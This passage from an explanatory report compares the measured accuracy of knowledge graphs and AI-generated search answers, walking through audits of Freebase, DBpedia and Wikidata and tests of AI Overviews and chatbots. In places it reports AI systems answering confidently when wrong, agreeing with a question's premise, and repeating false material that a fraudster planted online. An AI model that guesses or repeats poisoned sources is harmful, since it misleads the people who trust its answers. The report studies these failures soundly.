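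A generated answer can also be false because the model accurately repeats a false source. Soon after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, one recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. 9to5Google traced the advice to a Reddit comment from about ten years earlier, and Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. Another overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished. Hardly anyone had asked that question before, and few serious pages discuss it, so the system had little else to draw on.

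Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes in response, including limits on satire and on advice from user-generated content. It also said many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some of answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. By its count, fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview produced content that broke its policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it leaves out wrong answers that are neither.

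In June, Fortune (2024) cited a finding by The Verge that asking how much glue to add to a pizza could still bring up the advice to use it. 9to5Google reported that the overviews were now drawing on news articles about the original mistake. Those articles quoted the advice in order to mock it, and a passage that contains the quotation without the mockery looks like real advice.

People can also plant false material on purpose. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a fraud case in which the FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. He and an accomplice allegedly took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, mostly through fake investments. He presented himself as a player on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. According to the court documents, when some victims grew suspicious and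 looked him up, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. He also seems to have posted screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team.

This worked for much the same reason as the article about eating rocks. Nobody else had reason to write about whether this man played football, so his own posts were the main material on the subject. A system could have caught the lie by checking the team's list of players, but only if it treated the absence of his name as evidence against his claim.

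Some errors arise even when every source is correct. A knowledge graph gives each entity an identifier, but passages from web pages usually contain only names. If a novelist and a swimmer are both called Ilse Varga, a search for the name may give the model pages about both, and the model may write a fluent paragraph about a novelist who swam at the Olympics. Some mix-ups of this kind have led to lawsuits.

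A model can also merge details about two people without using a search engine. In the Turing Award test by Hogan and colleagues, one model generated the claim that Adolfo Guzmán-Arenas, who never won the prize, had shared Manuel Blum's award for work on complexity theory, which was Blum's field. Hogan and colleagues note that such an error may come from several pieces of training text "mashed together", which makes it hard to trace to any one of them.

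Summarising can also introduce errors, because qualifications are easy to cut. Suppose an interview says that Varga hopes to finish her next novel by spring, and the answer says that it will appear in spring. The answer may seem to match the source, but it has changed a hope of finishing the book into a claim that it will be published. Google acknowledges that AI Mode and AI Overviews may "misinterpret web content or miss context".

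The model may also add a detail that no source contains. Xu and colleagues compared claims in AI Overviews with the cited pages and found that 7.0% of the claims did not appear in the text they could retrieve. Some of those details may have been in parts of a page that their program missed. In a clearer case, Hogan and colleagues asked a model with web search for Fellows of the ACM, a society for computer scientists, who were born in Latin America. It reported searching five sites and named three people, none of whom was on the society's official list for the region.

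### Different answers to the same query

A knowledge graph lookup returns the same answer until somebody changes the triple. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, because developers usually have it sample from the more probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. If a model assigns "Graz" a probability of 60% and "Vienna" 40%, about four in ten people who ask will read "Vienna".

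Answers can also vary because the extra queries, and the pages they find, may differ from one search to the next. Google replaces the model from time to time as well. PPC Land (2026) dates the switch to Gemini 3 in AI Overviews to 27 January 2026. The wording of the question also matters. Google gives the example of asking AI Mode why an iguana is a good pet, or why it isn't. Each question may get an answer that agrees with its premise.

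Errors in generated answers are hard to document. In May 2024, Google advised people who saw a strange screenshot to run the search themselves. If the same error appears, the screenshot is probably genuine, but a different answer does not prove that it was fake.

Variation between answers can help a reader spot errors, though. Google suggests asking several versions of a question, and researchers have used disagreement between a model's answers to detect hallucinations. Three different birthdays for Adam Kalai were good evidence that the model was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that retrieves the same joke each time will repeat the same error, such as recommending glue on pizza.

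### Abstention has to be trained or imposed

Kalai and colleagues observe that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and an instruction to say "I don't know" to everything else. This is close to a graph lookup and has the same low coverage. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of their paper, concludes that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that no model will ever answer every question correctly because some questions have no available answer.

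A missing fact does not stop a language model from generating an answer, because there is always a most probable next token. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and it has to become more probable than an answer for the model to write it. Developers can encourage this in training, for example by rewarding statements that the retrieved pages support, as Google does for AI Mode.

They can also use a separate program to decide whether to answer. According to a Google help page, AI Mode sometimes shows a set of links when confidence in the answer is too low. An engine can also withhold answers for whole classes of queries. Fortune cites research by BrightEdge, a marketing company, in which the share of searches with an AI Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's queries were not representative.

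Withholding answers in this way also blocks some that would have been right. To be more selective, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to read the internal components they had identified and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which search companies have for their own models but outside researchers lack.

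## How often knowledge graph facts are wrong

Marchesin and Silvello (2025) note in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* that real knowledge graphs are too large for people to check every triple. Published accuracy figures therefore come from samples or automatic checks, and some of the best-known figures don't measure whether the facts are true.

### Estimating accuracy from a sample

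A knowledge graph's accuracy is the share of its triples that are correct. To estimate it, researchers draw triples at random, have people judge each one, and report the share judged correct with a confidence interval. If they repeated this with many samples, about 95 of every 100 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Suppose the judges find 380 of 400 triples correct. The estimate is 95%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of

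1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

so the interval runs from about 93% to 97%. The size of the graph hardly matters. A sample of 400 gives almost the same margin for a million triples as for a billion, but halving the margin takes four times as many judgements.

The formula is unreliable when a graph is very accurate. If all 50 triples in a sample are correct, the margin of error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. Yet a graph with 6% of its facts wrong would produce a perfect sample of 50 about one time in 22. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (2024) lists these zero-width intervals among the faults of the standard method.

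Checking randomly chosen triples is slow because each may concern a new subject, so a judge might research an actor and then a river. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, proposed a faster design that groups triples by a shared feature, usually their subject. A group's chance of selection is proportional to its size, and judges check only a few triples from each selected group. A judge who has read about an actor can then check several facts about that person, and the accuracy estimate remains unbiased.

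In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) used a version of this design to measure the accuracy of entity resolution. A program had made 11,184 links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. After judging 2,749 of them, the researchers estimated that 91.5% were correct, give or take 4.7 percentage points. They counted a link as wrong if it led to the wrong entry or one that was too general. The margin is wide for so many judgements, presumably because links for the same term tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra judgement adds little information.

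Language models could judge facts more cheaply than people, but in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024), they performed about as well as low-quality human annotators and tended to overestimate accuracy. In later work, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello used the models' predictions only to sort triples into groups of similar expected accuracy before sampling. Mistaken predictions then make the sampling less efficient but don't bias the accuracy estimate.

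### Stored facts and looked-up facts

A random sample gives every stored triple the same weight, but searchers look up some facts far more often than others. In a hypothetical graph, 90% of the triples concern obscure entities, and 6% of those are wrong. The other 10% concern famous entities, and 1% of those are wrong. A random sample would show an error rate of about 5.5%, but if nine in ten lookups concern the famous entities, only about 1.5% of answers will be wrong.

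Frequently looked-up facts can also have a higher error rate than others. Facts about people in the news change faster, and their Wikipedia pages attract more vandals, as the false report of Sam Altman's death showed. The DBpedia audit by Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso accounted for this difference by prioritizing facts that are more useful in applications. The estimates for YAGO2, Freebase and NELL that follow do not weight facts by how often people look them up, so none of them measures the error rate of graph answers.

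### Estimates for YAGO2, Freebase and NELL

In their review, Nickel and colleagues put the accuracy of Freebase at 99% and that of YAGO2, a graph that programs built largely from the structured parts of Wikipedia, at over 95%. The Freebase figure has a much weaker basis than the YAGO2 figure, which comes from people inspecting a sample of facts.

Their footnote for it leads to a blog post, The Noisy Channel's *CIKM 2011 Industry Event* (2011), which summarises a talk by John Giannandrea, who co-founded the company that created Freebase. Google had bought the company the year before. Giannandrea said that Freebase provided "99% accuracy at the 95th percentile". The blogger, who was working partly from someone else's live notes, admitted not knowing what this meant.

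Two readers offered explanations in the comments. One recalled the company's staff saying that 95 of every 100 "reconciliations" were 99% accurate. Reconciliation was Freebase's term for matching incoming data to entities already in the graph. The other reader understood the 95% as the confidence level used to choose a sample size. Several people then checked each match in the sample, and if more than 1% failed, Freebase rejected the whole batch.

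Both explanations concern matching, so the figure would not cover a false date of birth attached to the right person. Under the second explanation, 99% is also a threshold that new batches of data had to meet, not a measurement of the finished graph. Giannandrea said in the same talk that quality varied across Freebase. The 99% that Dong later gave for Google's Knowledge Graph was also a requirement, so neither number measures how many facts people checked and found true.

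*KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) gives firmer numbers for two small sets of facts. The first set had 1,860 facts about sport from NELL, a graph that a program builds by reading web pages, and 91.34% were correct. The second had 1,386 facts on a range of subjects from YAGO2, and 99.20% were correct. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged every fact in both sets, with links to web searches in case they were unsure.

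The second decimal place is not very reliable. On 100 random facts, the researchers reported a 93% correlation between these workers' labels and experts' labels, so a few mistaken judgements could easily outweigh a difference of half a percentage point.

Ojha and Talukdar also chose facts that were connected by inference rules, rather than sampling either graph at random. For example, if an arena is a team's home stadium and the team's home city is Detroit, then the arena is in Detroit. Facts connected in this way may well be more reliable than isolated ones.

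The researchers chose them to reduce the number of human judgements. Once a worker had confirmed one fact, the researchers' method used the rules to infer whether related facts were correct. It came within 0.5 percentage points of the NELL figure after 140 human judgements, whereas random sampling used 623 and was off by 1.3 points.

The gap between NELL and YAGO2 fits the expectation that programs make more mistakes with ordinary web text than with Wikipedia's infoboxes. The comparison is only suggestive, because only one of the two sets was limited to sport.

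### Google's own panels

Google does not publish its Knowledge Graph, so outsiders can't draw a random sample of facts from it. They can only run searches and check the knowledge panels that appear.

Conductor, a search marketing firm, checked knowledge graph panels for problems in 2012, shortly after the graph launched. Schwartz reports the results in *Google’s Knowledge Graph Has An Error 20% Of The Time*. Conductor found a problem with 20% of the panels for the 50 top trending people on Google (10 of 50) and 4% of those for the top 50 on the Forbes list of celebrities (2 of 50), or 12% overall. The 20% in the headline covers only the trending group.

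Neither figure is a rate of false facts, because Conductor checked whether each panel exactly matched the person's Wikipedia entry, according to the description of the method quoted in *Study Purports to Show Google Knowledge Graph Results Often Outdated* (Murrell, 2012). When a panel did not match, Conductor searched the entry's history to find out how many days behind the panel was. Many of the mismatched panels were two to four days behind.

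The study therefore measured how quickly Google copied Wikipedia. It would have counted a panel that repeated a Wikipedia error as a match, and a correct panel as a mismatch if someone had just vandalised the entry. It also scored each panel as a whole, so one outdated detail counted the same as a panel full of errors.

The groups were also small. If we treat the 50 trending people as a random sample of people in the news, the 20% has a confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The combined 12% depends on Conductor's choice to study equal numbers of trending and established celebrities, and there is no reason to think that searches divide that way. The difference between the two groups is more informative, because it suggests that panels were most often out of date for the people searchers were most curious about.

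No later study seems to have measured the accuracy of Google's panels across a broad range of subjects. *Searching for Representation* (2021), a study of search results for members of the US Congress, cites a 2018 audit by Lurie and Mustafaraj that found the panels for news publishers inconsistent and reliant on Wikipedia. In *Evaluation of Online Consumer Health Information for Idiopathic Scoliosis*, physicians scored the information that a Google search returned about this curvature of the spine. Google's panel scored 15.67 out of 70, the lowest of all the sources, while the overall average was 47.63 out of 75. But this was a single panel, and a short summary can score badly for omissions even if every statement in it is true.

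### Type checks on DBpedia

Open graphs are easier to study, and a program can check every triple in them against the schema. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) did this for about 600,000 triples from DBpedia, another graph extracted from Wikipedia, to find triples that a program could safely turn into sentences.

In DBpedia, a relation can specify the type of entity that should appear at each end. For "birthplace", the types are animal, which includes people, and place. The triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, birthplace, Baghdad) passes this type check because DBpedia classes Ibn al-Tilmidh as a person and Baghdad as a city. The triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad) fails because a city is not an occupation.

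The researchers took triples about entities on two lists of articles that every Wikipedia should have, and about 1,000 randomly chosen entities. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Entities | Triples | Types match | A type is undefined | Types contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essential articles | 120,162 | 33% | 50% | 16% |
| 10,000 essential articles | 575,871 | 36% | 49% | 15% |
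| 1,000 random articles | 5,830 | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Only about a third of the triples from the essential articles passed the full check. About half neither passed nor failed, usually because the relation had no expected types specified, and sometimes because the entity, such as Wales, had no type. Andrade and colleagues also report much lower averages, such as 13% for the shorter list. These averages weight every subject category equally, so on the longer list mathematics, with 2,967 triples, counts as much as geography, with 266,450.

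Even a contradiction doesn't prove that a fact is false. The relation "academic discipline" was defined as applying to academic journals, so the triple linking Albert Einstein to physics failed the check. The researchers rewrote the definitions of dozens of relations by hand and repeated the check on a smaller set of triples that they had also judged themselves. The share of acceptable triples that passed rose from 49% to 73%, although the facts hadn't changed.

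A false fact can also pass the type check, since a wrong birthplace is usually still a place. Ojha and Talukdar give a worse example, in which a graph wrongly classifies the Taj Mahal as a state, so a triple that places the city of Detroit in the state of Taj Mahal has the right types.

Andrade and colleagues report that human annotators judged up to 98% of the triples they selected to be valid. The guidelines required annotators to accept any triple that made sense, regardless of its factual accuracy, so this figure doesn't measure how many triples were true.

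### Deleted and rule-breaking statements in Wikidata

Wikidata keeps old versions of its data, so researchers can study what its editors have removed. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues compared 311 weekly copies going back to October 2014. They found that editors had permanently removed 76.5 million statements, at a time when the graph contained about 1.15 billion.

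Dividing one number by the other gives nearly 7%, but this is not an error rate. About 28% of the removed statements involved duplicate entities that editors had merged. Of the removed dates, 61.5% were replaced by the same date in a different format. Editors also replaced 14 million pieces of text, often for reasons of style, such as adding a full stop after the initial in "Pamela C Rasmussen". But the count leaves out false statements that nobody had noticed.

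Editors can also keep a statement that is superseded or known to be wrong in the graph but mark it as deprecated, as with the claim that Pluto is a planet. Shenoy and colleagues found ten million deprecated statements. About 90% of them used five relations, most of which record measurements of celestial objects, so the total reflects the habits of astronomy editors more than the general frequency of errors.

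Wikidata also has type rules, which can be mandatory, normal or suggested. The subject was of the wrong type in 0.08% of statements under mandatory rules, 0.76% under normal rules and 20% under suggested rules. Few statements fall under suggested rules, so the overall rate was about 0.7%.

This is far below the share of contradictions in DBpedia, but the two graphs have different rules. Wikidata's rules can list many acceptable types and individual exceptions, though some are still too narrow. The relation "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke the rule. In 28 of them, the subject was a vein and the statement recorded the direction of blood flow.

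Rule violations seem to help editors find bad statements, or at least to coincide with them. Of the removed statements subject to a mandatory type rule, a third had broken it, compared with 0.08% of those still in the graph.

### Facts that are missing

These figures cover only the triples that a graph contains, so deleting doubtful triples can make a graph more accurate but less complete. Suppose a graph has 1,000 triples, of which 950 are true, and its owner deletes the 100 most doubtful. If 40 of those were false, accuracy rises from 95% to almost 99%, but the graph loses 60 true facts. For this reason, Färber and Rettinger (2018), in *Which Knowledge Graph Is Best for Me?*, treat accuracy and completeness as separate dimensions of quality.

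Some missing statements can be detected from the graph alone. If Wikidata records that one person is married to another, it should also record the marriage in the other direction. Shenoy and colleagues found that about 88% of the 4,849 statements naming a step-parent had no matching statement in the step-parent's entry. A program could add the matching statement, but it can't determine whether a true statement is missing or the existing one is false. These checks also require one of the two statements to be present, so they can't detect a marriage that nobody has recorded.

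Measuring completeness properly would require a full list of what the graph should contain, and most subjects have no such list. A reader of The Noisy Channel's post made this point about Freebase, whose coverage the reader thought was excellent for countries and American politicians but only passable for books. The blogger suggested a method for limited subjects, such as companies based in Dubai. Researchers could gather a very broad list of candidates, pick some at random, remove by hand any that didn't belong, and count how many of the rest were in the graph.

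Every knowledge graph that researchers have examined closely covers some subjects more fully than others. Färber and Rettinger found that media made up 77% of Freebase's content, partly because Freebase had imported a large music database. In the DBpedia study, entities from the list of 1,000 essential articles appeared in an average of 120 triples each, compared with fewer than six for randomly chosen entities.

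Accuracy figures for knowledge graphs can leave out large gaps in the data. Freebase's schema required a birthplace for every person, but 71% of the birthplaces were missing. Even if 99% of the recorded birthplaces were right, a lookup would have given the correct answer for only about 29 of every 100 people. The share of successful searches was probably higher, because people mostly search for well-known people, whose entries tend to be fuller.

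## How often generated search answers are wrong

Anyone can test Google's AI Overviews by searching for questions with known answers, whereas outsiders cannot sample the facts in its Knowledge Graph. In the best-known such test, about 9% of the overviews were wrong in early 2026. Error rates in other tests of generated answers range from under 10% to more than 60%, largely because the tests set different tasks and counted errors differently.

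### The Oumi test of AI Overviews

In tests by Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Oumi ran the tests for the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026 in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Both tests used the same 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions with known answers. Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions in the October test, and Google had upgraded to Gemini 3 by the February test.

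*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains how Oumi captured the overviews. Google challenges automated searches with a test for robots, so Oumi used a browser program modified to hide signs of automation. For each question, the program ran the search, expanded the overview, took a screenshot and saved the links. Other software turned the screenshot into text. If Google showed no overview, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary.

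Most links in an overview lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi downloaded these passages and analysed an overview only if every link led to a passage and the program could find the text. This left 1,609 overviews from the February round, or 37% of the questions. Oumi excluded overviews that cited a PDF or a whole page, and their accuracy may have been different.

Two language models judged the overviews. GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer (Webb calls this judge GPT-4 in one place), and HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. A person then checked a sample of the judgements. For 25 accurate overviews, Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives from Oumi's model. Since 3% of 25 is less than one overview, the figure presumably counts individual claims, of which there would have been about 75, still a small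 sample for validating a judge.

The published figures rest on three different bases.

| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, Gemini 3 | 91% | 1,609 overviews |
| Correct, and every claim supported, Gemini 3 | 39% | the same 1,609 |
| Claims supported, Gemini 3 | 67% | 4,876 claims in those overviews |
| Correct, but at least one claim unsupported, Gemini 2 | 37% | 158 questions with usable overviews in both rounds |
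| Correct, but at least one claim unsupported, Gemini 3 | 56% | the same 158 |

An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it got other details wrong. It could give the right year for an artist's birth and add the wrong city, for example, so the share of overviews with at least one false statement was probably higher than 9%. The support test covered every claim, and an overview failed if any claim lacked support. Overviews contained three claims on average, which is why only 39% of them passed although 67% of claims did.

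The Times reported the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but in Webb's chart they are shares of all 158 answers. As shares of correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. Either way, the increase is too large to be due to sampling chance. The gain in accuracy on the same 158 questions, from 89% to 94%, is less certain because it amounts to about eight fewer wrong answers. The better-known increase from 85% to 91% may be based on many more overviews, but Webb doesn't say how many were used to calculate the 85%.

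Google does not disclose what text Gemini received, so the support figures also depend on Oumi's assumption that it received only the cited passages and each page's title and address. A claim taken from another paragraph of the same page would count as unsupported. This may help explain why the unsupported share was only 7.0% for Xu and colleagues, who did not limit their check to the linked passages.

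Some of the wrong answers came from conflicting sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that contained both years. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of the 5,380 sources in the analysis.

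In other cases, Google found a good source but still gave a wrong answer. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another case, in which the overview cited a suitable tourism page but named the Neuse River, instead of the Little River, as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

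### What SimpleQA measures

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a test of how much language models know without looking anything up. A human trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The trainer then read answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer answered the question independently, and OpenAI discarded it if the two trainers disagreed.

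GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered 38.2% of the questions correctly from memory, declined to answer 1.0%, and got the other 60.8% wrong. The questions were designed to be answered from memory, but AI Overviews could use web pages in Oumi's test. According to the Times article, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own analysis, and Google considers AI Overviews more accurate than Gemini on its own.

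Most SimpleQA questions are the kind a knowledge graph also answers. The answer is a date for about 33% of them, a person for 24%, a number for 15% and a place for 10%. Wikipedia, from which graphs take many of their facts, was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A single triple would answer when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The number of games a basketball player appeared in for one college team in one season would need more elaborate storage. A graph could hold that too, though many probably don't.

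### Google's objections

Google rejected the study. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes a spokesperson who said the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Each complaint has some merit.

The answer key contains mistakes. When Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, they traced 2.8% of the results to faults in the data, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. If 3% of the key was faulty and Google's answers to those questions were reasonable but all marked wrong, its true error rate would have been about 6% instead of 9%.

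The share of faulty questions may be higher than that. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller set that Google made from the original. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. They also balanced the topics and types of answer. This left 1,218 questions, and they then dropped 145 (12%), mostly because the wording was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The share of faulty questions in SimpleQA as a whole may be below 12%, because the earlier steps favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a bad answer key is especially likely to be one of these.

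Google told Oumi that it would have preferred a test on SimpleQA Verified. Webb replied that the choice should make little difference, because a Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, for instance, are indeed close, at 55.1 on the original SimpleQA and 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified. These scores combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

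But the similarity partly results from how Google built the set. Removing and repairing faulty questions raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4. To keep the test difficult, Haas and colleagues then discarded 73 questions that the leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. These scores also come from models working without search. Haas and colleagues say that performance on SimpleQA Verified is "near perfect" with search and other tools, but they give no figure. AI Overviews might therefore score noticeably higher than 91% on it, but neither Oumi nor Google seems to have published such a test.

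The complaint about one AI grading another is weaker, at least for the accuracy figures, because comparing a short answer with a key is easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that a ChatGPT model had graded and disagreed with two of the grades. However, Overviews are longer, and Haas and colleagues found that the same method became unreliable when an answer was hedged, gave an approximate number or included extra information. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is harder still, so the 39% and 67% are less certain than the 91%.

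Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unrealistic questions was "somewhat valid". He also thought that testing the product through its ordinary interface was a good method, and the only one available to outsiders. Benchmark designers often choose questions that a model has failed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another benchmark, starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users but keeps only those that are still challenging for models. Error rates on such tests are likely to be higher than on everyday questions of the same type.

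In other ways, SimpleQA is easier than real searching. Every answer was available on at least two websites and had not changed since 2023, while people also search for things that are disputed, recent or missing from the web. The questions and answers are also public, so a search engine might retrieve the answers directly. It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the obscurity of the questions, and Google has not published an accuracy rate for AI Overviews on real searches.

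The 9% error rate for AI Overviews comes from Oumi's second round in February 2026. The model has also changed since then, and the current rate on the same questions may well be lower. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026. Before that launch, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3's in tests by Artificial Analysis, which uses the term for how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

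### Questions about the news

SimpleQA leaves out facts that change, which generated answers are especially likely to get wrong. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were "no credible reports" of his death, although a *Daily Mail* headline about it appeared just below.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, conducted the broadest study of news answers. It covers AI assistants that search the web. The researchers considered including AI Overviews but left them out because Google often showed none for questions about current news.

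For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

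EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers. This figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it isn't a rate of false answers, although the press release presents it as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as a missing link or a source that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20%.

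Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as any other assistant, but 72% of its answers had sourcing problems. The four assistants differed little on accuracy, with problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary searchers would add this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

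Results varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. They found them in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup and 14% of those about where Elon Musk comes from. The last two questions are the closest to a knowledge graph lookup.

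In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Pope Francis in at least one answer to the simple question "Who is the Pope?", although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him a few weeks earlier. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death, a contradiction much like the one in Sam Altman's knowledge panel.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the overall improvement is probably real, but the change in accuracy could be chance. The comparison may understate the progress because the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones.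 The EBU was still citing its October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had probably not completed another round by then.

Newer models have done much better on a different news test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, all with web search, on 2,100 factual questions. The questions came from same-day BBC stories across six regional services over two weeks in February 2026. The best systems chose the right option more than 90% of the time, even for events the BBC had reported only hours earlier. Suzgun and colleagues call this a "step change" over earlier tests of the same kind.

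The same systems scored 11–13% lower when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one, which leaves the best at roughly 80%. That figure is more relevant to search, where systems aren't given a list of options that includes the right answer.

### The Tow Center test of March 2025

*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports an older and much higher figure from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The center's researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot, unlike the other tools, declined more often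 than it answered.

The Tow Center's test measured whether a tool could trace a quotation to its source. A tool that failed might still have answered a factual question about the same story correctly, so the 60% figure is not a general error rate for search answers. It also comes from older products. Suzgun and colleagues have since tested Grok 4 and GPT-5, and the BBC's comparison suggests that linking had begun to improve within months. In the BBC's December 2024 sample, 25 answers, mostly from Gemini, had no direct link to a source, compared with one in the second round. Without a repeat of the test, it is unclear how current tools would do on the Tow Center's task.

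### Outdated rules and rates

Out-of-date information is also a recurring problem in tests of practical questions. In a 2026 project described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but some presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several chatbots also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to the whole country.

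Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar errors in answers about money. Gemini had the highest accuracy score, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity had the lowest, at 58%. When asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. A web search helps with such questions only if the model uses a page with the new rate, and many more pages may have the old one.

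### Questions that contain a false claim

Some tests measure how often a system repeats false claims it is asked about. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Part of the increase came from the chatbots answering more often. According to NewsGuard findings quoted in the EBU report, they declined to respond to 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025, after they had gained access to live web searches. If the 18% is a share of all prompts, the chatbots repeated a false claim in about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024. The error rate per answer would then have risen from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than from 18% to 35%.

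AI Overviews can also pick up an assumption from the wording of a search. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) summarises an Australian study of two conspiracy theories. One is that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather, and the other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers wrote some neutral queries and others that a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation", and collected Google's first page of results for a week in January 2026. Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3 at the end of that month, so an earlier model may have written some or all of the answers.

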